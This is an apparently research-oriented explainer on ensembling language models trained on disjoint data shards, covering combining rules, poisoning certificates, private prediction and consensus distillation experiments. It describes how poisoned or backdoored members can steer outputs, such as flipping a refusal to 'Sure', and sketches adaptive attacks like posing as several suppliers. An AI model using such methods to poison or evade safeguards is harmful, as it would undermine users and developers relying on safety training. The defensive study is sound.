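# Combining language models trained on separate data, one token at a time

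## What is combined, and what the guarantee is about

Partition-based ensembling is a way to limit how much a few training examples can affect the text that a system generates. A developer splits the training data into S disjoint parts, called shards, and trains one language model on each. To generate text, the system runs all S models, called member models, and combines their predictions each time it picks the next word or piece of a word. Each training example is in only one shard, so it can influence only one member, and a combining rule that requires broad agreement keeps that member's influence on the text small.

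Developers build such ensembles for two purposes. One is to resist data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or edits training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) look for proofs, called certificates, that no attack within a stated budget can change a given output, or that none can make the model produce a specified output.

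The other purpose is to hide individual records. Language models memorise some of their training text. *Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that a model trained on sentences beginning "My social security number is" is much more likely to produce the real number than a random one. Submix trains its members on disjoint parts of a private corpus, with all of one user's text in the same part. If the members agree on what comes next, the next token cannot reveal anything specific to one user. This approach is called private prediction. It limits what each output reveals but does not protect the model weights, so it suits a company whose users can prompt the model but never obtain it. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) works in the same setting but trains on 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly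 half of them.

A poisoning attacker writes some of the training data, while an attacker seeking private records writes prompts and studies the answers. The system between the training data and the answers is largely the same in both cases.

### From a distribution to a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000. Its input is a prefix, which consists of the prompt and any tokens the system has generated so far. The model uses the prefix to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

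The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. Given the prefix "So long and thanks for", the model scores "all" at 1.2, "the" at 0.9, "your" at 0.1 and "that" at −0.5. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The system still has to pick one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all", and the resulting text tends to be generic and repetitive. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. But a real vocabulary has thousands of odd tokens, and although each is very unlikely, together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences. The usual compromise is temperature sampling, which divides every score by a number τ before applying softmax. At τ = 0.5, the probability of "all" rises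 to 0.59 and that of "that" falls to 0.02. At τ = 0.1, the probability of "all" is 0.95, and as τ approaches zero the procedure becomes greedy decoding.

The system appends each output token to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer prefix. This is called autoregressive generation.

### The loop with many models

With an ensemble, the procedure runs as follows.

1. **Split.** The developer assigns every training example to one of S shards. In one experiment Ghitu and Wicker cut 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 shards of 100 examples each; in another they cut a dataset of human preference judgements into 20.
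2. **Train.** The developer trains one member model per shard, separately. Most current systems take a single pretrained base model and fit a small set of extra weights, an adapter, to each shard. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, who built their private-prediction system PMixED this way, point out that adapters are what make a large ensemble practical: the server stores the base model once and swaps the adapters in and out.
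3. **Predict.** Every member receives the same prefix and computes its own next-token distribution.
4. **Combine.** A fixed rule turns the S distributions into one token. The simplest rule is a vote, in which each member names a token and the most-named token wins; other rules average the probabilities or keep only what all members support.
5. **Append and repeat.** The chosen token joins the prefix of every member, including those that voted for something else.

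At each position, all the members predict the next token of one shared text, rather than writing separate answers to be compared at the end. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loop. It contrasts the loop with merging the adapters' weights into one model, which fixes the combination once instead of checking agreement at every token.

The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, because all the members are fine-tuned from the same base model. Ginart and colleagues state this limit for their own system.

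### What the attacker may do

Ghitu and Wicker assume a strong attacker who knows the dataset, the model architecture, the training order and the training settings. The attacker may change inputs, labels or both, and a poisoned example may contain anything. The only restriction is the poisoning budget k, the number of training examples the attacker may add, remove or alter.

The analysis assumes that an attacker who changes even one example in a shard completely controls that shard's member model and can make it predict anything on any prefix. One bad example will rarely do so much in practice, but the assumption removes the need to bound how far one example can shift a trained neural network, which nobody can do tightly for models of this kind. The attacker's best strategy is then to put each change in a different shard, so k changes corrupt at most k members, and at least S − k behave exactly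 as before.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the work on image classifiers from which the method comes, counts an insertion or a deletion as one change. It counts an edit as two, a deletion followed by an insertion, because the edited example may land in a different shard from the original, in which case both shards change. Ghitu and Wicker's formal definition counts the same way. A budget of eight changes therefore allows eight inserted examples but only four edited ones.

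The developer's data does not have to be clean for the certificate to apply. The certificate compares the ensemble trained on the data at hand with the ensemble trained on any dataset within k changes of it. If someone has already added k or fewer poisoned examples, the clean dataset is within that range, so a certified token is the one the ensemble would have chosen without the poison, though it may not be a good token.

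This threat model also covers most backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until the prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd word the attacker put in the poisoned examples. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), partition voting protects against such attacks as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data. The guarantee doesn't cover a prompt that misleads models trained on clean data, since it may mislead all S members.

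A budget counted in examples suits an attacker who slips a few items into a large pool, but it works badly when an entire data supplier is corrupt. Hashing would scatter that supplier's thousands of examples over every shard, making the certificate useless. Narang and colleagues study this case and train one model per supplier instead, so a bad supplier corrupts only one model, however many examples it contributed.

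### Counting votes in an ordinary classifier

In Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation, a developer might split a set of labelled photographs into 50 shards and train a classifier on each. If 30 classifiers vote "cat" for a new photograph, 12 vote "dog" and 8 vote for other labels, the ensemble returns "cat", the label with the most votes.

An attacker who corrupts one shard can at best turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the lead of 18 by two. After eight such changes "cat" still wins by 22 to 20, and after nine the vote is tied at 21. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label with the lower number, so the prediction survives nine changes if "cat" has the lower number and eight if it does not. The proof does not depend on the network's internals or on what the poisoned photographs look like.

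The guarantee needs the votes from untouched shards to stay exactly the same, which depends on how the developer splits the data and trains the models. If the developer filled the shards in file order, with the first thousand photographs in shard one, the next thousand in shard two and so on, inserting one photograph at the top of the file would push an example across every boundary and change all 50 shards. Levine and Feizi avoid this by assigning each example with a hash function, a fixed calculation on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of shards and use the remainder. Adding, deleting or reordering other examples therefore doesn't change which shard a photograph goes to.

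Training must also be reproducible, so that the same shard always yields the same model. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each shard before training and set the random seed from the shard's number. The training recipe they borrowed rescaled images with constants computed from the entire training set, so one poisoned image could have slightly changed every classifier. They recomputed the constants separately for each shard. A developer who tuned language models' training settings on the pooled, untrusted data would likewise expose every model to the influence of poisoned examples from other shards.

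For language models, reproducibility also matters during generation. Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but on ordinary servers it often does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, even with no attacker involved. Sampling also introduces randomness. In one experiment, Ghitu and Wicker's members vote at a temperature of 0.25, so comparing two training sets makes sense only if the random draws are the same for both.

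Splitting also has a price in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi report the following:

| Shards | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none: under half correct |

The last column counts an image only if the ensemble labels it correctly and has a certificate for it. The largest possible certificate is about half the number of shards, so adding shards raises that limit, but each classifier then learns from less data and the votes are more divided. On handwritten digits, which are easier, the vote was still right for 96% of images with 1,200 shards, and the certificates for half of the test images covered 448 changes. Fine-tuned language models presumably suffer less from small shards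 than classifiers trained from scratch, since each one starts from a base model that can already write.

### What changes when the output is text

Classifying text raises no new difficulty in principle, because each text still gets one label. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) applies partition and voting to tasks such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Splitting the data by example gave weak guarantees, which held only when less than 1% of the training texts were poisoned. *TextGuard* therefore splits the words of each text among the groups, so that a given trigger word always falls into the same group and corrupts only the classifier trained on that group.

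The argument fails for generation in a more basic way, because each chosen token changes the input to all later votes. Suppose 20 members vote on the first token of a reply to a dangerous request, with 13 for "Sorry" and 7 for "Sure", and that after "Sorry" all 20 would agree on a comma. The comma looks very safe on its own, because an attacker who corrupted nine shards would still lose that vote by 11 to 9. But corrupting four shards is enough to make the first token "Sure", by 11 votes to 9. The vote on the comma then never takes place, and all 20 members, including the 16 that the attacker never touched, go on to predict what follows "Sure".

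A vote count at one position is therefore a certificate only for an ensemble that reached that position with the same prefix. Ghitu and Wicker call it unsound to apply Deep Partition Aggregation naively to later tokens for this reason.

Treating the whole reply as a single label would probably not solve the problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reply of 100 tokens has 50,000^100 possible labels, or roughly 10^470. Twenty members could easily write twenty different replies, perhaps all saying much the same thing, and no reply would have a lead to certify.

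The large output space also makes it less obvious what a developer should want a certificate to guarantee. In one of Ghitu and Wicker's examples, a laboratory instruction to add 2.3g of a compound becomes an instruction to pipette 2.2g of a different one, and almost any change to such an instruction matters. In another, two pieces of cleaning advice open with "You" and "To", a harmless difference, but the second goes on to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. A proof that the first token cannot change would not address that danger, and the developer would get more from a proof that the ensemble cannot produce the harmful phrase. The distinction matters little for a classifier with few labels, because it has few possible wrong answers. For text, an attacker may need very different numbers of poisoned examples to change a token and to produce a harmful phrase.

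## Choosing the rule that combines the predictions

The combining rule determines how much harm a corrupted member model can do. Under some rules, one corrupted member among twenty can control the next token by itself, so training the other nineteen separately gives no protection. Other rules keep each token's probability close to the values the uncorrupted members gave it, but they tend to lose some of the useful behaviour those members learned.

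S is the number of members, and p_i(v) is the probability that member i gives to token v after the current prefix. Each rule first scores every token.

| Rule | Score of token v |
|---|---|
| Plurality vote | The number of members that name v |
| Average | The sum of all p_i(v), divided by S |
| Product | The S-th root of all p_i(v) multiplied together |
| Minimum | The smallest p_i(v) |
| Quorum | The q-th largest p_i(v), for a threshold q that the developer sets |
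| Base-relative minimum | The base model's probability for v, plus the smallest change that every member made in the same direction (no change if they moved in different directions) |

A vote outputs the token with the highest score. Under the other rules, the system divides each score by the sum of all the scores, so that they add up to one, and picks a token from the resulting distribution. The minimum rule fails at this rescaling step.

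### What one corrupted member can do

Suppose an ensemble of two members must choose the first token of a reply to a dangerous request. The honest member gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90, "I" 0.09 and "Sure" 0.01. The attacker wants "Sure" and fully controls the other member, so that member gives "Sure" a probability of 1.

| | "Sorry" | "I" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest member | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
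| Corrupted member | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.505 |
| Product, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum, before rescaling | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A vote between these two members is a tie, so voting needs a larger ensemble. With more members, one corrupted member can shift the lead by at most two votes, which is why Ghitu and Wicker can build certificates on voting. Voting loses information because it ignores the probabilities behind each member's choice, so a member that gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one that gives it a probability of 1. But this also means that a corrupted member can't increase its influence by giving its choice a higher probability.

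The average gives "Sure" a probability of about one half, so greedy decoding chooses it. In an ensemble of S members, one corrupted member contributes at most 1/S to any token's probability. With 20 members that is 5%, and greedy decoding would ignore it wherever the honest members give another token a clearly higher probability. With random sampling, the attacker's token would still have a 5% chance at every position, so over 100 tokens the attacker would get at least one token of its choice with a probability above 99%.

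The product does worse, because a zero from one member removes a token whatever probability the others give it. A real softmax never outputs exactly zero, but if the corrupted member gave "Sorry" and "I" one millionth each, the product would still give "Sure" a probability of about 99%. Multiplying probabilities amounts to averaging the members' raw scores before the softmax, and those scores have no upper or lower limit, so a single member with extreme enough scores can outweigh any number of others.

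Taking the minimum caps each token's score at the probability the uncorrupted member gave it, so "Sure" scores at most 0.01. But the corrupted member has also reduced "Sorry" and "I" to zero, which leaves "Sure" with the only nonzero score. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 then raises "Sure" from 0.01 to 1.

### One family of means

The average, product and minimum rules are all generalised means. A generalised mean raises each member's probability to a power τ, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1 this is the ordinary average. It becomes the product rule as τ approaches zero, the minimum as τ goes to minus infinity, and the maximum as τ goes to plus infinity. If two members give a token probabilities of 0.64 and 0.04, the maximum is 0.64, the average is 0.34, the product rule's score is 0.16, the harmonic mean (τ = −1) is about 0.075, and the minimum is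 0.04.

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that each of these means is the best compromise between the members under some measure of distance between distributions. When τ is zero or below, a token gets zero probability if any member gives it zero. They call these rules consensus-seeking. When τ is above zero, a token keeps some probability if any member supports it. In their text-generation tests, the consensus-seeking rules, especially the product, gave more accurate answers than averaging did, so requiring agreement between members does not necessarily lower quality.

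They also found that multiplying predictions one token at a time can favour different answers from multiplying the probabilities of complete answers. They gave GPT-2, a small early language model, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two predictions at every step favoured bland continuations such as "a great guy", because "a" is a plausible next word after both openings. Multiplying the probabilities of complete answers favoured "Carl Sagan", who was both a physicist and an author.

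The distance that matters most for security is the largest factor by which the combined distribution exceeds any member's probability for any token. The minimum makes this factor as small as possible, and Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove a more general version of this result in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. In the two-member example, the factor is still 100. No rule that always outputs a token can guarantee a smaller factor without knowing which member is honest, so the remaining option is to output nothing.

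### When the minimum should abstain

The danger of rescaling depends on Z, the sum of the minimum scores, which is the probability mass that all members have in common. With two members, Z equals one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) proved in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that the combined model produces any given output at most 1/Z times as often as either member does.

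To stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works, they trained two models on disjoint halves of the data, so that each work was in only one half. In their example, each model outputs a different memorised text half the time, and otherwise both follow the same distribution. Each model gives the other's memorised text zero probability, so the minimum is zero for both texts and the combined model never produces either. The remaining probabilities sum to Z = 0.5, so rescaling doubles them.

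A developer can turn the bound into a rule for abstaining. If the system outputs a token only when Z is at least 0.5, no token can be more than twice as likely as it is under the honest member. In the example with "Sure", Z is 0.01, so the system would stop. Alternatively, the system could skip the rescaling and output "Sure" 1% of the time, as the honest member would, and nothing the other 99%.

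Either way, an attacker who corrupts a member can stop the system from producing output at any point. Falling back to the base model prevents this, but the attacker then controls when the base model takes over.

How often honest members would trigger such a rule depends on how similar they are. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on disjoint parts of a web corpus and combined them token by token. For models with 350 million parameters, the average logarithm of 1/Z was 0.23, or 7% of the entropy of the next token, which suggests that the two models usually shared 80% or more of their probability. Models about a third of that size shared less. The combined models predicted text slightly better, with a loss of 3.16 for the minimum and 3.13 for the product, compared with 3.2 for each member alone. However, each member was trained on half the data, and a single model trained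 on all of it might have done better than the combined models.

An average over prompts can obscure the ones that matter. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) constructs a deliberately tainted training procedure under which the combined model reproduces its training data. This is consistent with the theorem because the bound varies by prompt and is useless where the models' predictions barely overlap. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) also trains two models on separate sets of protected works, but adapts the combining rule instead of fixing it in advance.

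### Falling back to the base model

Narang and colleagues settle disagreements using the members' common base model, which the attacker cannot alter. Their rule, the base-relative minimum, compares each member's probability for a token with the base model's. If every member raised the token's probability, the score is the base probability plus the smallest rise. If every member lowered it, the score is the base probability minus the smallest fall. If some raised it and others did not, the score is the base probability.

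The score therefore always lies between the base model's probability and that of any member. When all members raise a token's probability above the base model's, the score uses the smallest rise, so it cannot exceed any member's probability. When all lower it, the score uses the smallest fall, so it cannot drop below any member's probability. Otherwise, the score equals the base probability, which is one end of the range. These limits apply to every member, including an honest one, however many of the others the attacker controls.

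Suppose the base model in the running example gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.60, "I" 0.30 and "Sure" 0.10. The honest member raised "Sorry" and the corrupted one lowered it, so "Sorry" keeps its base value of 0.60 as its score. Both members lowered "I", so the rule applies the smaller decrease, which gives 0.09. The members moved "Sure" in opposite directions, so it also keeps its base value, 0.10. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.76 for "Sorry", 0.11 for "I" and 0.13 for "Sure".

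Rescaling does little damage here because the attacker cannot push the sum of the scores below the probability that the base model and the honest member share, which is 0.70 in the example. A token's final probability is therefore at most 1/0.70, or about 1.4, times the larger of its probabilities under the base model and the honest member. Narang and colleagues point out that with two members, the rule amounts to taking the median of the base model's probability and the two members' probabilities.

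The corrupted member still had an effect. The honest member had learned to output "Sure" only 1% of the time, but the ensemble outputs it 13% of the time, slightly more often than the base model. One corrupted member can undo what all the honest members learned, but it cannot push the ensemble much beyond the base model. The rule therefore protects well against bad behavior that fine-tuning might add, but poorly when fine-tuning is meant to remove bad behavior the base model already has, as in safety training.

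The fallback also weakens the effect of useful agreement. In an example from Narang and colleagues, the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, one member gives them 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and the other gives them 0.38, 0 and 0.62. The members agree only on the first token, which both raise. The minimum gives that token a probability of 1, whereas the base-relative minimum gives it 0.30 and leaves the rest to the two tokens they disagree on.

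### Requiring a quorum

Taking the minimum probability lets any one member block a token. A quorum relaxes this by scoring each token with its q-th largest probability, so only q members need to support it. An attacker must corrupt at least q members to raise a token's score above every honest member's probability, because with fewer, at least one of the q largest probabilities comes from an honest member. To push the score below every honest member's probability, the attacker must leave fewer than q members honest. With S members in total, the rule therefore withstands up to q − 1 corrupted members against raising a score and up to S − q against lowering one.

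The two numbers always add up to S − 1, so raising the threshold increases one and decreases the other. With four members, the choices are as follows.

| Threshold q | Corrupted members withstood when raising a token | Corrupted members withstood when lowering a token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the maximum) | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 (the minimum) | 3 | 0 |

In the bottom row, three corrupted members out of four cannot raise a token's score before rescaling, but they can still raise its final probability by lowering the scores of the other tokens. The attacker in the two-member example made "Sure" win this way. To be safe after rescaling, an ensemble has to withstand attempts both to raise and to lower scores. The best threshold for that is the median, which tolerates any minority of corrupted members. If the running example gains a second honest member that agrees with the first,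 the median scores are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the corrupted member has no effect. When honest members disagree, the corrupted member can still influence which of them the result favors.

Kalai and colleagues prove that if a majority of members are honest, the chance that the rescaled median produces something unsafe is at most the sum of the honest members' own chances, divided by the amount of probability their predictions all share. If 11 of 21 members are honest, each of the 11 has a one in a thousand chance of producing an unsafe token, and their shared probability is 0.5, the bound is 2.2%. Kalai and colleagues mainly study complete responses, for which they develop a different procedure, but the theorem also holds for single tokens.

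### Multi-Source Consensus Distillation

Narang and colleagues compared the minimum, the base-relative minimum and the quorum in experiments. Their method, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, starts with an ensemble of models, one per data supplier, each fine-tuned for the same task. The ensemble writes a new response to every prompt in the suppliers' data, token by token. The developer then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on these responses. Users interact only with the student, which takes as much compute to run as any single model.

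The method assumes that the developer knows which supplier each example came from, and that more suppliers teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. A quorum threshold should be higher than the number of suppliers teaching any one unwanted behaviour, but no higher than the number teaching the wanted one. The developer never observes these numbers and has to guess them from what is known about the suppliers.

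Training a single model on all the data, with the usual penalty for diverging from any member, would avoid the need for an ensemble, but it would not let an unaffected member cancel another member's increase in a token's probability. Narang and colleagues show that this penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, pulls the model towards the members' average or their product, depending on the direction in which it is measured. If one of two members makes a token ten times as likely as the base model does and the other leaves its probability unchanged, the average keeps a 5.5-fold increase and the product at least a 3.2-fold one.

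Their experiments cover three kinds of unwanted behaviour.

In the simplest experiment, two datasets of 1,000 responses both teach the model to end with a line starting "Joke:", which stands in for the wanted skill. One dataset also teaches it to begin every reply with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". A student trained on responses generated with the minimum rule kept the joke line in 301 of 320 replies (94.1%) and never produced either prefix. The ensemble it learned from kept the line in 305.

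The next experiment hides the unwanted behaviour in number sequences. Earlier research on subliminal learning had found that a model told to prefer an animal can pass the preference on through number sequences it writes, even though they never mention the animal. Narang and colleagues built two datasets, each mixing joke examples with such sequences. The sequences in one dataset came from a model told to prefer pandas, and those in the other from a model told to prefer eagles. Filtering for harmful content would be useless because the sequences contain none. With the base-relative minimum, the student kept the joke line in 86.2% of replies, and its preferences for the two animals exceeded the base model's by a combined 0.55 percentage points.

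In the third experiment, four members all learned to recognise what a user of a voice assistant wants, from a public dataset called MASSIVE, and between one and three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. On their own, the three members trained to give bad advice gave harmful answers to 49–58% of the medical questions. Students trained with the base-relative minimum gave harmful answers to 2.5–5.0%, and identified the user's intent correctly in 86.4–87.5% of cases, compared with 65.8% for the base model.

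The rules differ in how many harmful answers their ensembles gave before any student learned from them. The table shows the number of harmful answers out of 80 for the ensembles and for two simpler ways of using the same data.

| Members with bad medical training | Quorum of three | Minimum | Base-relative minimum | Averaging the adapters' weights | One model trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
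| 1 of 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 of 4 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 of 4 | 36 | 13 | 3 | 29 | 34 |

The quorum column fits the arithmetic above. With a quorum of three out of four, one bad member can neither raise a harmful token nor suppress a good one, and the ensemble gave one harmful answer. Two bad members are still too few to raise a harmful token but can suppress a good one, and harmful answers rose to 13. Three bad members form a quorum by themselves, and the ensemble did almost as badly as they did.

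With one bad member, the minimum gave more harmful answers than the quorum (8 out of 80, compared with 1), even though it sounds stricter. This is probably because the bad member could remove the good tokens. The sample is small, with five answers to each of 16 questions, and the uncertainty ranges for the two counts overlap.

The base-relative minimum gave steady results throughout, as expected, since it needs only one member that hasn't learned to give harmful answers. It also benefited from a base model that gave only one harmful answer in 80, so falling back to that model was nearly always safe. The rule would have looked worse with a base model that gave harmful medical answers more often.

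The quorum is worth its risks when some suppliers' data doesn't teach the wanted behaviour. In a variant of the first experiment, one of four datasets lacked the joke line, and the minimum lost the line in all 128 replies. A quorum of three kept it in 104, and its student in 115, still without any of the unwanted prefixes. However, unanimity does not always become harder to reach in a larger ensemble. With eight members that had all learned the joke line, the minimum kept it in 117 of 128 replies, which surprised Narang and colleagues. Members that gave the joke line a low probability were mostly uncertain and did not strongly favour ending the reply there.

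Members can also agree in meaning but differ in wording. When one dataset introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", taking the minimum kept either label in only 5 of 128 replies. A step that Narang and colleagues call semantic smoothing raised this to 111. Before the system combines the predictions, each member drafts four short continuations, and a separate model measures how similar they are in meaning. Each member's distribution then gives some probability to tokens that begin similar drafts from other members. This test was easy because the software reduced each draft that began with a label to the label alone before comparing them. Smoothing also weakens the worst-case argument for the minimum, which assumes that a corrupted member can't raise a token's probability in an honest member's distribution. With smoothing, it can do so by drafting a similar enough continuation.

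The rules also work on models that differ only in their instructions. Narang and colleagues told two copies of a commercial model to tell jokes, but gave each a different animal preference. On Kimi K2.6, the base-relative minimum cut the excess preference from 34–41% to 1.5%. It abstained on 0.5% of the questions about animals, compared with 22% for the minimum. With an older OpenAI model and a more strongly worded preference, the minimum abstained on three-quarters of the animal questions, because each copy gave nearly all its probability to its own animal and no token was likely under both.

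Distillation mostly preserved these results. The exception was an ensemble with five members trained on bad medical advice and one on good. Using the base-relative minimum, the ensemble gave 5 harmful answers in 320, while its student gave 12 and told fewer jokes. Narang and colleagues caution that the two runs also differed in other ways. A worst-case bound on an ensemble's tokens does not automatically apply to a student fine-tuned on thousands of its responses, and they claim no certificate for the student.

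The largest gap in the evidence, as Narang and colleagues acknowledge, is that none of the suppliers in these experiments knew the combining rule or tried to defeat it. Apart from the bad habit they had learned, the bad members predicted text normally, so they gave most ordinary tokens a reasonable probability. An attacker who knew that the developer would use the minimum could try to produce a member like the one in the running example, which gives very low probability to every token but one. It is not known whether anyone can do this through training data alone on the prompts that matter. An attacker could also pose as several independent suppliers to create the agreement that the method relies on. The experiments also used datasets built for the purpose, so they do not establish that datasets collected independently for the same task would differ enough in their faults.

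### When most members are corrupted

A vote fails once the attacker controls a majority of the models. *The Consensus Trap* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for votes on final answers, no rule that treats all models and all answers alike can fix this. Suppose three of five models answer A and two answer B. The corrupted models could be the two that answered B or the three that answered A. The votes are the same in both cases, so such a rule cannot be right in both.

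To get around this, they have five copies of a model write one answer together. The copies take turns adding at most 100 tokens at a time to shared reasoning, so an honest copy can correct an error before the answer is complete. The system runs this process five times and takes a vote on the results. There are no shards in this setup, and the corrupted copies are those whose prompts include an extra sentence asserting that a particular wrong answer is correct.

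Across five models and six sets of mathematics and logic problems, taking turns was 25.1 percentage points more accurate than voting when three or four of the five copies were corrupted, and made almost no difference on average when one or two were. With Llama-3.3-70B and three corrupted copies, taking turns instead of voting raised accuracy on a task about tracking shuffled objects from 0.8% to 89.1%. Other models gained much less, and Mistral-Small lost 4.6 points on that task with four corrupted copies.

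Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the honest turns helped more than the corrupted ones hurt. Two honest copies can prevail over three corrupted ones only if their corrections together outweigh the total damage. On 32 mathematics problems, they measured how each turn shifted the odds between the right answer and the planted one. Averaged over full rounds, in which every copy had a turn, an honest turn raised the log-odds of the right answer by 0.35 and a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.05.

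A corrupted copy in this experiment was therefore a fairly mild opponent. It had a wrong hint, but it kept reasoning from what the others had written, and the problems had answers that an honest copy could check. The threat model for data poisoning allows a corrupted member to write anything. Taking turns would then be the weakest arrangement discussed here, because each member has sole control of the text for up to 100 tokens, and a harmful instruction in those tokens would reach the user before an honest member could object.

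## Certifying a single token

In a vote, each corrupted member controls one vote per token, so a developer can certify a token by counting votes. The count gives a stability radius, the smallest number of poisoned examples that could change the chosen token, and a validity radius, the smallest number that could make the ensemble choose one particular unwanted token. Both assume that all members received the same prefix. This is guaranteed only for the first token of a reply, so certifying later tokens requires a further argument.

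A "flip" means changing one member's vote, and k is the number of flips. Under the worst-case assumption, one poisoned example is enough to cause a flip.

### The stability radius

Suppose the chosen token a has V_a votes and a rival c has V_c votes. As in the vote on the cat photograph, the most damaging flip moves a vote from a to c, which narrows the gap by two. After k such flips, c wins outright if 2k > V_a − V_c.

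To account for ties, let e_c be 1 if c would beat a in a tie, and 0 otherwise. The rival then wins once 2k is greater than V_a − V_c − e_c, and the smallest such k is

(V_a − V_c − e_c) / 2, rounded down, plus 1.

The stability radius is the lowest value of this expression over all rivals. Fewer flips than this cannot change the token. Levine and Feizi introduced this certificate for classifiers. A gap of at least 2k + 1 votes certifies the token against k flips, regardless of how ties are broken.

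The radius is exact if the attacker controls every shard that contains a poisoned example, because the flips in the derivation are then a working attack. If one example is not enough to control a member, the true radius is larger.

### The validity radius

Now let t be the unwanted token, with v votes before the attack. The attacker corrupts k members that had voted for other tokens and makes them all vote for t, which then has v + k votes. To win outright, t needs every rival to finish with at most v + k − 1. A rival c that started with V_c votes must therefore lose at least V_c − v − k + 1 of them, or none if that number is negative. The attacker has only k flips to cover all these losses, so the attack succeeds exactly when

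Σ max(0, V_c − v − k + 1) ≤ k,

where the sum runs over all tokens other than t. As k grows, the left side falls or stays the same and the right side rises, so the validity radius is the first k that satisfies the inequality. For any rival that t would beat in a tie, the "+ 1" drops out.

A large vocabulary does not make this harder to compute. Rivals without votes add nothing to the sum, so at most S terms matter, even with 50,000 tokens to choose from. Apart from ties, all tokens without votes also have the same validity radius, so one calculation covers nearly the whole vocabulary.

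Suppose 20 members cast 10 votes for "Sorry", 10 for "I" and none for "Sure", and "Sorry" wins the tie. The stability radius is 1, because one flip can give "I" the lead. Making "Sure" win takes more flips, because the attacker has to take votes from both leaders. Seven flips give "Sure" 7 votes and leave the other two tokens with 7 and 6 at best, so "Sure" can only tie. Eight flips give it 8 votes and can leave the others with 6 each. The validity radius of "Sure" is therefore 8, or 7 if it wins ties.

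Comparing "Sure" with only the chosen token would give 6, because it leaves out the ten votes for "I". This lower figure is safe to use but understates the protection.

The two radii can also be close. If "Sorry" has 12 votes, "I" has 5 and "Sure" has 3, four flips are enough to put "I" ahead of "Sorry" by 9 to 8. "Sure" needs five flips, all taken from "Sorry", which leaves "Sure" with 8 votes, "Sorry" with 7 and "I" with 5. After four flips, "Sure" would still trail "Sorry" by 7 to 8.

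The table below shows how the radii depend on the spread of 20 votes, assuming that the chosen token wins ties and the unwanted token loses them.

| Votes | Stability radius | Validity radius of a token with no votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for one token | 11 | 11 |
| 10 for each of two tokens | 1 | 8 |
| 5 for each of four tokens | 1 | 5 |
| 1 for each of twenty tokens | 1 | 2 |

When the members split evenly between two acceptable openings, all stability is lost, but most of the protection against a third token remains. When their choices are spread more widely, that protection is lost too. In the last row, two poisoned examples are enough to produce any token in the vocabulary.

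A developer usually wants to rule out more than one token. The radius for a list of unwanted tokens is the smallest of their individual radii. If the list contains every token except the chosen one, this is the stability radius, and the validity certificate adds nothing. Ghitu and Wicker's experiment on software tools comes close to this case because it counts a call to any incorrect tool as unsafe. Validity certificates are most useful when the list is short and the runner-up is not on it.

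### Targeted Partition Aggregation

Ghitu and Wicker compute validity radii with an algorithm they call Targeted Partition Aggregation, which follows the attacker's best strategy step by step. The attacker moves votes from the leading token to t until the leader ties with the second-place token. The attacker then lowers those two together until they reach the third, then lowers all three, and so on until t passes them. Taking a vote from a lower-ranked token would still raise t by one, but it would not lower the count that t has to beat.

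The attack becomes less efficient as more tokens share the lead. Against a single leader, each flip narrows the gap by two. Against two tied leaders, two flips take one vote from each and give t two, so they narrow the gap by three. With s tied leaders, s flips narrow the gap by s + 1, so closing a gap of g votes takes about g × s/(s + 1) flips. In the 10–10–0 vote this is 10 × 2/3, or 6.7, which is why "Sure" can draw level with seven flips and needs eight to win.

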